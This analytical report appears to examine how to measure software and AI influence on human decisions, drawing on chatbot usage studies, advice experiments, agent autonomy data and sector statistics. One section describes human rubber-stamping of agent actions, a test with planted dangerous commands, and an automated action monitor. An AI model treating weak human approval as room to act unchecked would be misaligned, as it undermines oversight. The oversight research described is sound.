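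The study rates this on a four-point scale: none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, the user outsources many decisions across different parts of life. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 was rated severe. The researchers analysed 13,172 conversations rated moderate or severe, or about 0.9% of the sample if that was all of them. Including the study's other two measures (distorted beliefs and delegated moral judgements), about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with less than 1% in software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

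These rates do not estimate Claude's influence on decisions. The nurse's question would probably rate as mild because she asked for advice once and kept the final say, even if the answer determined what she did. Someone else could ask Claude to make every decision for a week but ignore all the answers.

The study also looked for actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample, it found signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. The main sign was regret, such as a user returning to say that a message they had sent "wasn't me". The count is presumably too low, since it misses anyone who regretted a decision without telling Claude. User ratings wouldn't reveal the missing cases either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average.

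Language models did the classifying here too. A small one screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest. In tests, the screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The larger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is an easy test on a four-point scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

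False alarms are a particular problem when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose a million conversations include 500 severe ones. A classifier that found all 500 but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 of the others would count about 1,000, twice the true number.

### Do people follow the advice?

In an experiment, researchers can observe both the conversation and the choice that follows. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean workers with workplace pensions chose an investment portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI, and could then revise their choice. The typical person who revised made about half of the recommended change. For example, if the AI had advised raising the share of stocks from 40% to 60%, they would have raised it to about 50%.

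An agreement rate would count this person as having overridden the AI, although its advice had moved a tenth of their savings. Participants also made changes unrelated to the recommendation. The advice changed how much risk they took but didn't get them a better return for that risk. Two leading AI models gave substantially different recommendations from the same information, so a saver's portfolio could depend on which chatbot they used.

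*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither AI nor human advice changed how much people chose to give to charity when real money was at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to a human's.

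The two results are compatible. Most people know how generous they want to be, but may have little idea how much of a pension to put in stocks. The charity experiment also compared advice with no advice. The pension experiment compared two opposing recommendations, which is closer to this report's definition of influence. The charity advice may have raised some donations and lowered others, so that the changes cancelled out in the average, as they did in the totals of the Dane County bail trial. With about 150 people assigned to each group, a modest effect would also have been easy to miss.

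Both experiments showed people the advice, but in ordinary life they have to seek it out. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), randomly chosen patients got access to a chatbot, and only 17% used it. The estimated effects on those who used it were roughly five times the average effect of having access. Patients with access said they were less inclined to follow medical advice, so a chatbot may also change how much weight people give to other advisers. The medical record would still list the doctor as the person who chose the treatment.

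In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of the 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, while 12% never did. All but one of the participants already used chatbots, so the general population probably asks less often.

### From messages to decisions

ChatGPT's users sent over 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to United Nations University. If 49% were Asking, that is about 1.2 billion a day. Turning this into a number of changed decisions requires three more quantities:

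decisions changed = Asking messages × share about a consequential decision ÷ messages per decision × share of those decisions that the advice changed

No usage study reports any of the three. The guesses in this table are all fairly easy to defend:

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Asking messages a day | 1.225 billion | 1.225 billion |
| Share about a consequential decision | 1% | 10% |
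| Messages per decision | 10 | 2 |
| Share of decisions changed | 5% | 20% |
| **Decisions changed a day** | about 61,000 | about 12 million |

The high result is 200 times the low one, so the calculation is not useful as an estimate, but it shows what to measure next. The share of chatbot use that concerns a consequential decision has the widest range and would be the easiest to narrow. OpenAI could run a classifier to detect whether the user is choosing between options that would materially affect someone's money, work, housing or care.

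Counting messages per decision is harder, because the nurse might ask about her job offer in four chats over two weeks, and then ask a rival chatbot. A company can't use transcripts to measure the share of decisions its chatbot changes. With users' consent, it could instead copy the university admissions experiment by randomly showing each user one of two equally sound answers that lean in different directions, then asking a month later what they did.

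Researchers would also need to say what the decisions had changed from. If ChatGPT had advised the nurse to accept the job, she might have moved. But if ChatGPT hadn't existed, a friend might have given her the same advice to stay. In that case, the chatbot strongly influenced her decision, but its existence made no difference to where she lives.

### How long agents act alone

AI agents act through tools, for example by running programs or sending emails, so the company that supplies an agent can often see what it did as well as what it advised. The June 2026 report found that when people used Anthropic's chatbot to produce a blog post or article, the median chat had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session with its coding agent, Claude Code, for the same kind of work contained a single human prompt.

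Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Working time is a poor measure of decision making, because a faster model could make the same choices in half the time and appear less autonomous.

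New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That seems reasonable, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they assign harder tasks.

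Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as editing a file) by other companies' agents built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, falling to 67% for the most complex tasks. Claude classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and some of the riskiest seemed to be security tests rather than real work.

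Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The distinction is useful because someone can still correct a reversible action, much as a platform can restore a post after an appeal. But reversibility is a poor guide to whether an action is consequential. An email confirming a lunch booking can't be unsent, but it matters little. A landlord's decision to wrongly refuse a tenant is consequential even though he could reverse it the next day if he found out about the mistake.

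### Approving a step, a plan or nothing

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to deal with 50 refund requests. The agent takes 200 actions, including reading emails, looking up orders, and paying or refusing each refund. The owner could approve every action, approve none, or approve a plan at the start, such as refunding anything returned within 30 days and refusing the rest.

| What the owner approves | Actions fully automated (of 200) | Refunds fully automated (of 50) | Was the plan fully automated? |
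|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 0% | 0% | No |
| The plan | 100% | 100% | No |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | Yes |

A count of actions or refunds doesn't show whether the owner thought hard about the 30-day rule or never looked at it. If the plan had listed all 50 refunds with a proposed answer for each, her one click to approve them would have reduced the automated share of refunds to zero, as with the supervisor who approved 500 recommendations at once.

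Users appear to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. The gap is smaller over a whole task. Someone asked to approve 16 actions, with an independent 3% chance of rejecting each, would also have a 39% chance of rejecting at least one. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, and some rejections may only be requests for a small change.

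Anthropic tested whether people were checking the actions they approved by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had approved 50 or more requests.

This experiment comes unusually close to measuring influence, because it changed what the software proposed and recorded what the person did. If none of the testers would have run the command on their own, its chance of approval rose from zero to 86% when the agent appeared to propose it, which is an influence of 0.86. That is close to the 0.90 for the invented underwriters at Bank B and far above the estimates for American judges. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and they might have been more careful with files they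 cared about.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode a second program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The program stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, though the company had an interest in showing that its new default was safe. Many actions that used to need a user's approval now count as fully automated. Even before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off.

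## Adding the sectors up

A single percentage for the whole economy needs a common scale for decisions as different as a refused mortgage and a removed post. Written for individual decisions, where decision i has weight wᵢ and software has influence Iᵢ on it, the first section's formula for the overall share is

Σ(wᵢ × Iᵢ) / Σwᵢ.

Both sums cover every decision, including those people make without software, for which I = 0. The bank's card payments and mortgages were easy to add up because the example gave the influence. For real sectors, the weights require judgement and the influence is mostly unknown.

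### Posts and mortgages

Content moderation and mortgage lending have unusually good records, so they make a useful test. The European Commission's database held about 3.8 billion moderation records from 180 days, or roughly 7.6 billion a year. American lenders received 10 million home loan applications in 2023, according to the *Summary of 2023 Data on Mortgage Lending* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. Nobody has measured software's influence across either set, so I use full automation as a proxy. The database gives a rate of 43% for moderation. There is no published figure for mortgages, so I assume 0%.

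If every decision has the same weight, the automated share of the total is 42.9%. Moderation decisions outnumber mortgage decisions 760 to one, so if lenders let software alone decide every mortgage, the share would rise only to 43.1%. Google Shopping could shift the share much more by filling in one field of a form differently.

More accurate counts wouldn't fix this. The 7.6 billion figure is unreliable, since the database's six-month total was only 2.4 billion in late June 2026, while *DSA Statements of Reasons* puts filings at a couple of billion a month, or around 24 billion a year. But mortgages would be well under 1% of the decisions at either rate.

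Even the mortgage count depends on definitions. Richardson's *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (2026) gives 13.5 million applications for 2025, a figure that probably includes loans that one lender bought from another. It counts 2.87 million home purchase loans that year, while *Home Purchase Loans Increased in Nearly 80% of Major Metropolitan Areas*, from the National Association of Realtors, counts 3.6 million. The lower count seems to cover only certain owner-occupied homes.

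Weighting by money reverses the result. Nossuli reports in *The Mortgage Market is Growing. Don't Confuse That With Recovery* that lenders made $2.12 trillion of mortgages in 2025. iEmergent's *What 2025 HMDA Data Tells Credit Unions About the Mortgage Market* (2026) puts the number of loans at 6.75 million, so the average was about $314,000. The weighting assumes that the 10 million applications from 2023 were for the same average amount, and it uses a guess of $1 for the amount at stake in each moderation record.

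A third option is to weight each sector by the number of people affected, counting each person once per sector. We assume that moderation affected 100 million people in a year, that each mortgage application came from a different household of 2.5 people, and that full automation was spread evenly among those people. These are guesses too.

| Weight | Moderation's share of the weight | Mortgages' share of the weight | Automated share of the total |
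|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision equal | 99.9% | 0.1% | 42.9% |
| Money at stake | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| People affected | 80% | 20% | 34% |

The same two sectors give 42.9%, 0.1% or 34%, even though what the software does stays the same. None of these figures is an estimate for a real population, because the posts are from the EU, the mortgages are American, and the data come from different years.

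Moderation would match mortgages in the second row only if the average moderation record had about $413 at stake. A listing without a price surely costs the shop far less than that, but closing the shop's account could cost it far more. Giving every record the same weight hides this difference, so weighting each kind of restriction separately would be better.

Weighting decisions by money also gives a $1.2 million loan twelve times the weight of a $100,000 loan, although refusing the smaller one may do more to change where a family lives. A decision to investigate a family for child neglect has no obvious dollar value. Counting the people affected avoids both problems, but it gives losing a post the same weight as losing a house.

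One could ask the public instead. Suppose people typically said that one wrongly refused mortgage was as bad as 10,000 wrongly removed posts. Mortgages would then have 93% of the weight, and the automated share would be 3%. People would disagree about that ratio, probably by a lot, so anyone publishing a total should also publish the figures for each kind of decision and let readers apply their own weights.

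### A range when influence is unknown

The calculation above used full automation because it had nothing better, but full automation is only a lower bound on influence. Influence is 1 when software decides alone and 0 when it produces no output. Everything else falls in between, as long as people don't reject recommendations just to defy the software. Therefore

full automation ≤ average influence ≤ coverage.

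Take an invented sector with 90% coverage and 2% full automation. Out of 1,000 decisions, software makes 20 alone, people make 880 after seeing its output, and people make 100 without it. If i is the average influence on the 880, the average for the sector is

(20 × 1 + 880 × i + 100 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.02 + 0.88i.

| How people treat the output | i | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 0 | 2% |
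| Like the judge in Dane County | 0.12 | 13% |
| Like the invented underwriters at Bank B | 0.90 | 81% |
| They always follow it | 1 | 90% |

The range is 88 percentage points wide. Unlike a margin of error, it would not narrow with ten times as many records of the same kind, because those records don't contain i.

Override rates can lower the upper bound, as with the lender's clerk. If people overrode 5% of the 880 recommendations, though, the bound would fall only from 90% to 86%.

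Both bounds can also be wrong. True influence could exceed the upper bound because coverage misses summaries written by software, job candidates hidden by software, and chatbots on employees' own phones. The lower bound can be too high if only the final outcome matters, since a platform may restore a post the day after software removes it.

The total across sectors ranges from the weighted average of the lower bounds to the weighted average of the upper bounds. If coverage is 100% in post moderation and 88% in mortgages (the figure for typical American mortgages in 2018 and 2019), the total is between 43% and almost 100% with equal weights, between 0.1% and 88% when weighted by money, and between 34% and 98% when weighted by people. Almost any percentage is therefore possible, depending on the choice of weights and bound.

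### Ninety-two million people

*Inescapable AI*, a November 2024 study from the American nonprofit TechTonic Justice, counts people instead of weighting decisions. Kevin De Liban, the nonprofit's founder and the study's author, concluded that essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States "have some basic aspect of their lives decided by AI". Low-income here means an income below twice the federal poverty line.

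His published totals suggest how he got there. He starts with a broad definition of AI that includes decades-old types of automation and algorithm. He then looks for any use of such software in an area of life and counts the low-income people it could reach. For example, The Nation's *We All Hate AI* reports that TechTonic Justice found that every state uses AI to determine eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. All 73 million low-income people in Medicaid therefore count as "exposed to AI-related decision-making".

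These are some of the larger and smaller counts:

| Area | Low-income people counted | Software that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 73 million | Eligibility, home-care assessment or approval of treatment |
| SNAP (food benefits) | 42 million | Eligibility or fraud detection |
| Housing | 39.8 million | Landlords' background checks |
| Work | 32.4 million low-wage workers | Hiring, monitoring, evaluation or setting gig workers' pay |
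| Private health insurance | 30.6 million | Approval of treatment |
| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 million | "Current or planned" uses in administering benefits |
| Limited English | 5 million | Translation in public offices, hospitals or courts |
| Child welfare | 72,000 | Predictions of neglect |

The counts for the study's twelve areas add up to about 266 million, nearly three for each of the 92 million low-income people. Health insurance alone accounts for 120 million when Medicare Advantage (private plans for older and disabled people) is included. Since that is more than 92 million, either many people appear in more than one group or the underlying sources define low income differently.

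With so much overlap, it would be surprising if many people escaped. If a person faces k decisions, and software independently has a chance p of being involved in each, then the chance that it is involved in at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 20% and k = 12, this is 93%. With 50 decisions it is 99.999%, although people still make four-fifths of the decisions without any software. Real decisions aren't independent, but the count will tend towards 100% as the study adds more areas of life or broadens its definition of AI.

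"Exposed" is also a much weaker standard than "decided", and weaker even than coverage, which requires software to have produced an output for the decision in question. A woman on Medicaid could count as exposed because her state uses software to check eligibility, even if a caseworker handled her file by hand. The disability count even includes uses that were only planned.

The method would probably also count nearly all rich Americans, since banks use software to check card payments for fraud and to score borrowers. The 92 million figure is therefore poor evidence that software decides more about the poor than about the rich. That could easily be true, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that researchers need to ask who delegates to AI, who benefits and who bears the risk of bad advice. But comparing the two groups requires using the same measure for both. If software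 had an average influence of 0.6 on decisions about the poorer half of a country and 0.2 on decisions about the richer half, a national figure of 0.4 would hide the gap, and a count of people exposed would show 100% for both.

A figure that is already close to 100% also has little room to rise. Medicaid and SNAP will recheck many people's eligibility more often from 2027, and Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes states giving some of that work to AI instead of government staff. This could be a large change for claimants, because a small mismatch between the incomes on two forms can make someone lose a benefit they qualify for, but the count would still be about 92 million.

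Exposure is useful instead for estimating how many people a fault in the software could affect. De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined hours of home care. TechTonic Justice says the algorithm cut care for 4,000 disabled people whose conditions had not improved. In Michigan, an automated system accused more than 60,000 people of unemployment fraud over two years with no human review, and the state's auditor general later found that 93% of the allegations were wrong, according to The Nation. TechTonic Justice puts the number of false accusations lower, at 40,000.

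By either number, this was a fully automated decision with terrible consequences, including bankruptcies and evictions. But someone wrongly billed $50,000 adds one to the count, the same as someone whose claim passed a routine identity check.

### Dashboards

Unlike De Liban's single estimate, the public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to track a trend. It collects indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, alongside related news. It was inspired by gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

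thinkwright's *AI Delegation Curve* combines its indicators into one score out of 100. The score for the second quarter of 2026 was 45.8, up 8.1 points since 2025, which took it from the "nominal" band to the "elevated" one. It covers nine domains: content moderation, trading, software development, customer support, credit, medical diagnosis, legal work, recruitment and education.

The project's documentation correctly says that the score is "not a literal claim" about the percentage of human decisions that AI makes, but the project's short description calls it an index of "what percentage of consequential decisions are delegated to AI". Another version of the documentation, reproduced in Svelte Themes' *Delegation Curve*, also describes it that way and compares the index to the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

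The comparison doesn't really work, because the Keeling Curve measures one substance in one unit. The index takes indicators such as surveys of AI adoption and rates of automated enforcement, converts each to a scale from 0 to 100, and averages them within each domain and then across domains. A direct percentage stays as it is. For a count, such as the number of approved medical AI products, someone has to choose a ceiling:

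score = 100 × (value − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose regulators have approved 1,000 products and the floor is zero. A ceiling of 2,000 gives a score of 50, and a ceiling of 5,000 gives 20. If that count were the whole score for medicine and the nine domains had equal weights, the choice between these ceilings would move the index by 3.3 points, or about 40% of its rise since 2025. Neither score would measure how many diagnoses the products had changed.

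Still, thinkwright publishes its data, formulas and weights, and keeps its old results. A critic can change the weights and rerun the calculation, which isn't possible with most figures on this subject. The index's score of 45.8 isn't a percentage of any identifiable quantity, but the index could still be a reasonable signal of direction if its indicators and ceilings stayed the same.

An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, adoption would be total, but programmers might get more of what they wanted than before.

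This applies to TechTonic Justice's count too. It includes 5 million people with limited English who encounter AI translation, and each is counted the same way whether a bad translation loses them a benefit or a good one lets them explain their case to an official for the first time.

Unfortunately, influence has the same weakness. A driver who follows her satnav lets software choose nearly every turn, but she still gets to the place she picked. Software that stops someone's benefits may have just as much influence, and the claimant has no say at all. One way to distinguish them would be to measure the person's influence as well:

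P(outcome | she wants it) − P(outcome | she doesn't want it).

This is close to 1 for arriving at the chosen destination and close to 0 for keeping the benefit. The two kinds of influence don't have to add up to 1, as with the manager and the software that both determined the same loans. Her wishes matter, not just her access to the controls. In the post's example, someone with a remote control for the universe isn't very powerful if nobody has told her what the buttons do.

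The post also suggests interviewing people who use AI and sending human reviewers cases that they ought to flag, to see whether they are rubber-stamping. A commenter liked the second idea but pointed out that it would mostly catch the failures its designers expected. It could miss a reviewer who notices an error but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or an organisation that takes months to act on a warning.

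### Four designs for a better estimate

No existing measure combines a known set of decisions with evidence of software's influence on them. Four designs could each supply part of such a measure. The costs given for them are rough judgements.

| Design | What it measures best | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of people, with each decision traced | Which decisions matter, and to whom | High, mostly for tracing | Misses rare decisions and ones people never learn about |
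| Sampled audits of decision logs | Coverage and full automation | Moderate, if the auditor has legal access | Logs seldom reveal influence |
| Trials that withhold the software's output | Influence | High for each workplace | Results may not apply elsewhere |
| Fixed basket of decisions | Change over time | Low to calculate, but needs data from the other designs | Goes out of date |

The survey would ask a random sample of people which important decisions others had made about them in the past year, such as on a loan, a job application, a tenancy or a benefit claim. It would also ask about choices they had made themselves with advice from software. With each person's permission, researchers would ask the organisation involved whether software had produced a recommendation and whether a person had acted on the case before the outcome.

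This is the only one of the four that starts from people's lives instead of from whatever organisations record. It would cover one population in one year, so it wouldn't mix European posts with American mortgages. Respondents could also rate how much each decision mattered to them, which would give the weights some basis. It could also give separate figures for rich and poor.

Tracing the decisions would be the hard part, because some organisations might not answer. Suppose organisations answered for 60% of the decisions and said that 30% of those were fully automated. The true share could be between 18%, if none of the other decisions were fully automated, and 58%, if all of them were. Companies with embarrassing answers might be the least willing to reply. In the EU, respondents could use their data protection rights to press for an answer, as OQ did with SCHUFA, although her case shows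 how long that can take.

The survey would also be bad at finding rare decisions. TechTonic Justice counts 72,000 low-income children whose families a child-welfare agency's software might flag. A random sample of 5,000 Americans of all ages would contain about one of them. The survey would also miss job candidates whom a recruiter's search had hidden, because they couldn't report a decision they had never heard about.

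Audits of logs could cover rare decisions if the auditor sampled each kind separately. A simple random sample of 10,000 of Google Shopping's 2.61 billion actions would have about a 2% chance of including any of the 4,666 account restrictions. If the auditor instead drew 500 at random from those restrictions alone, they could estimate the share that were fully automated to within four or five percentage points, and then give the restrictions their proper weight in the total.

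The auditor would need to inspect the files as well as count the entries, because X's moderation records show that a company can fill in its own forms very badly. Even then, the logs would mainly be useful for measuring coverage and full automation, not influence.

Some important decisions are rare enough that every one could be recorded. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies survey the people involved each time they make a high-stakes research decision, such as which research to prioritise, whether to start a training run or whether to release a model. Asking at the time makes the answers less dependent on memory, though staff may still underestimate how much an AI summary swayed them. The paper also proposes a list of actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval. Such a list would be easy to compile and would show what the systems are allowed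 to do, but not how often they do it. The paper notes that some of its measures might be too sensitive for a company to share with more than a few people in government.

Logs can't measure i, the software's influence on decisions where people see its output, so trials are needed to estimate it. If a trial in the invented sector with 90% coverage and 2% full automation found that i was between 0.08 and 0.16, the range for the sector would shrink from 2–90% to 9–16%.

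However, this assumes that the people in the trial are typical. One judge in Wisconsin can't represent every clerk with ten seconds per file, and the employers most willing to run a trial may be the ones most confident in their staff. As in Dane County, withholding a recommendation also wouldn't show the effect of reversing it. If trials are repeated to find a trend, a difference between 2026 and 2028 might come from the people rather than the software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, discussing trials that compare teams of people with AI systems, notes that participants' skills vary and that human performance is harder to reproduce than an AI system's.

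**A fixed basket** would work like a price index, which tracks the cost of a set list of goods so that a change in what people buy doesn't look like a change in prices. Here the list would contain kinds of decision, perhaps including mortgages, first-round job rejections, account closures and disability benefits. Their numbers and weights would stay at first-year levels, and only software's influence on them would change.

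Suppose a basket has two kinds of decision with equal weights, and all the numbers are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Software's influence on loans | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Moderation decisions | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Software's influence on moderation | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Software's share, current numbers** | 65% | 86% |
| **Software's share, fixed basket** | 65% | 70% |

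The share rises by 21 points with current numbers, but by only five with the basket fixed. The other 16 points come from the platform making more moderation decisions. Both figures are worth publishing, as with the benefits office's monthly reviews.

*Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* (2025) makes a similar distinction with measures from online shopping. If people buy online more often but the online share of their purchases stays flat, they are buying more in total, not just moving old purchases online. The article proposes separately tracking the frequency and share of decisions that people delegate to AI.

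The basket would need regular updating, like the basket behind a price index. Statisticians usually handle this by calculating figures for both the old and new baskets in the same year and joining the two series there. They would have to do this fairly often here. A basket chosen in 2020, for example, would probably have had no entry for a nurse asking a chatbot whether to take a job in another city.
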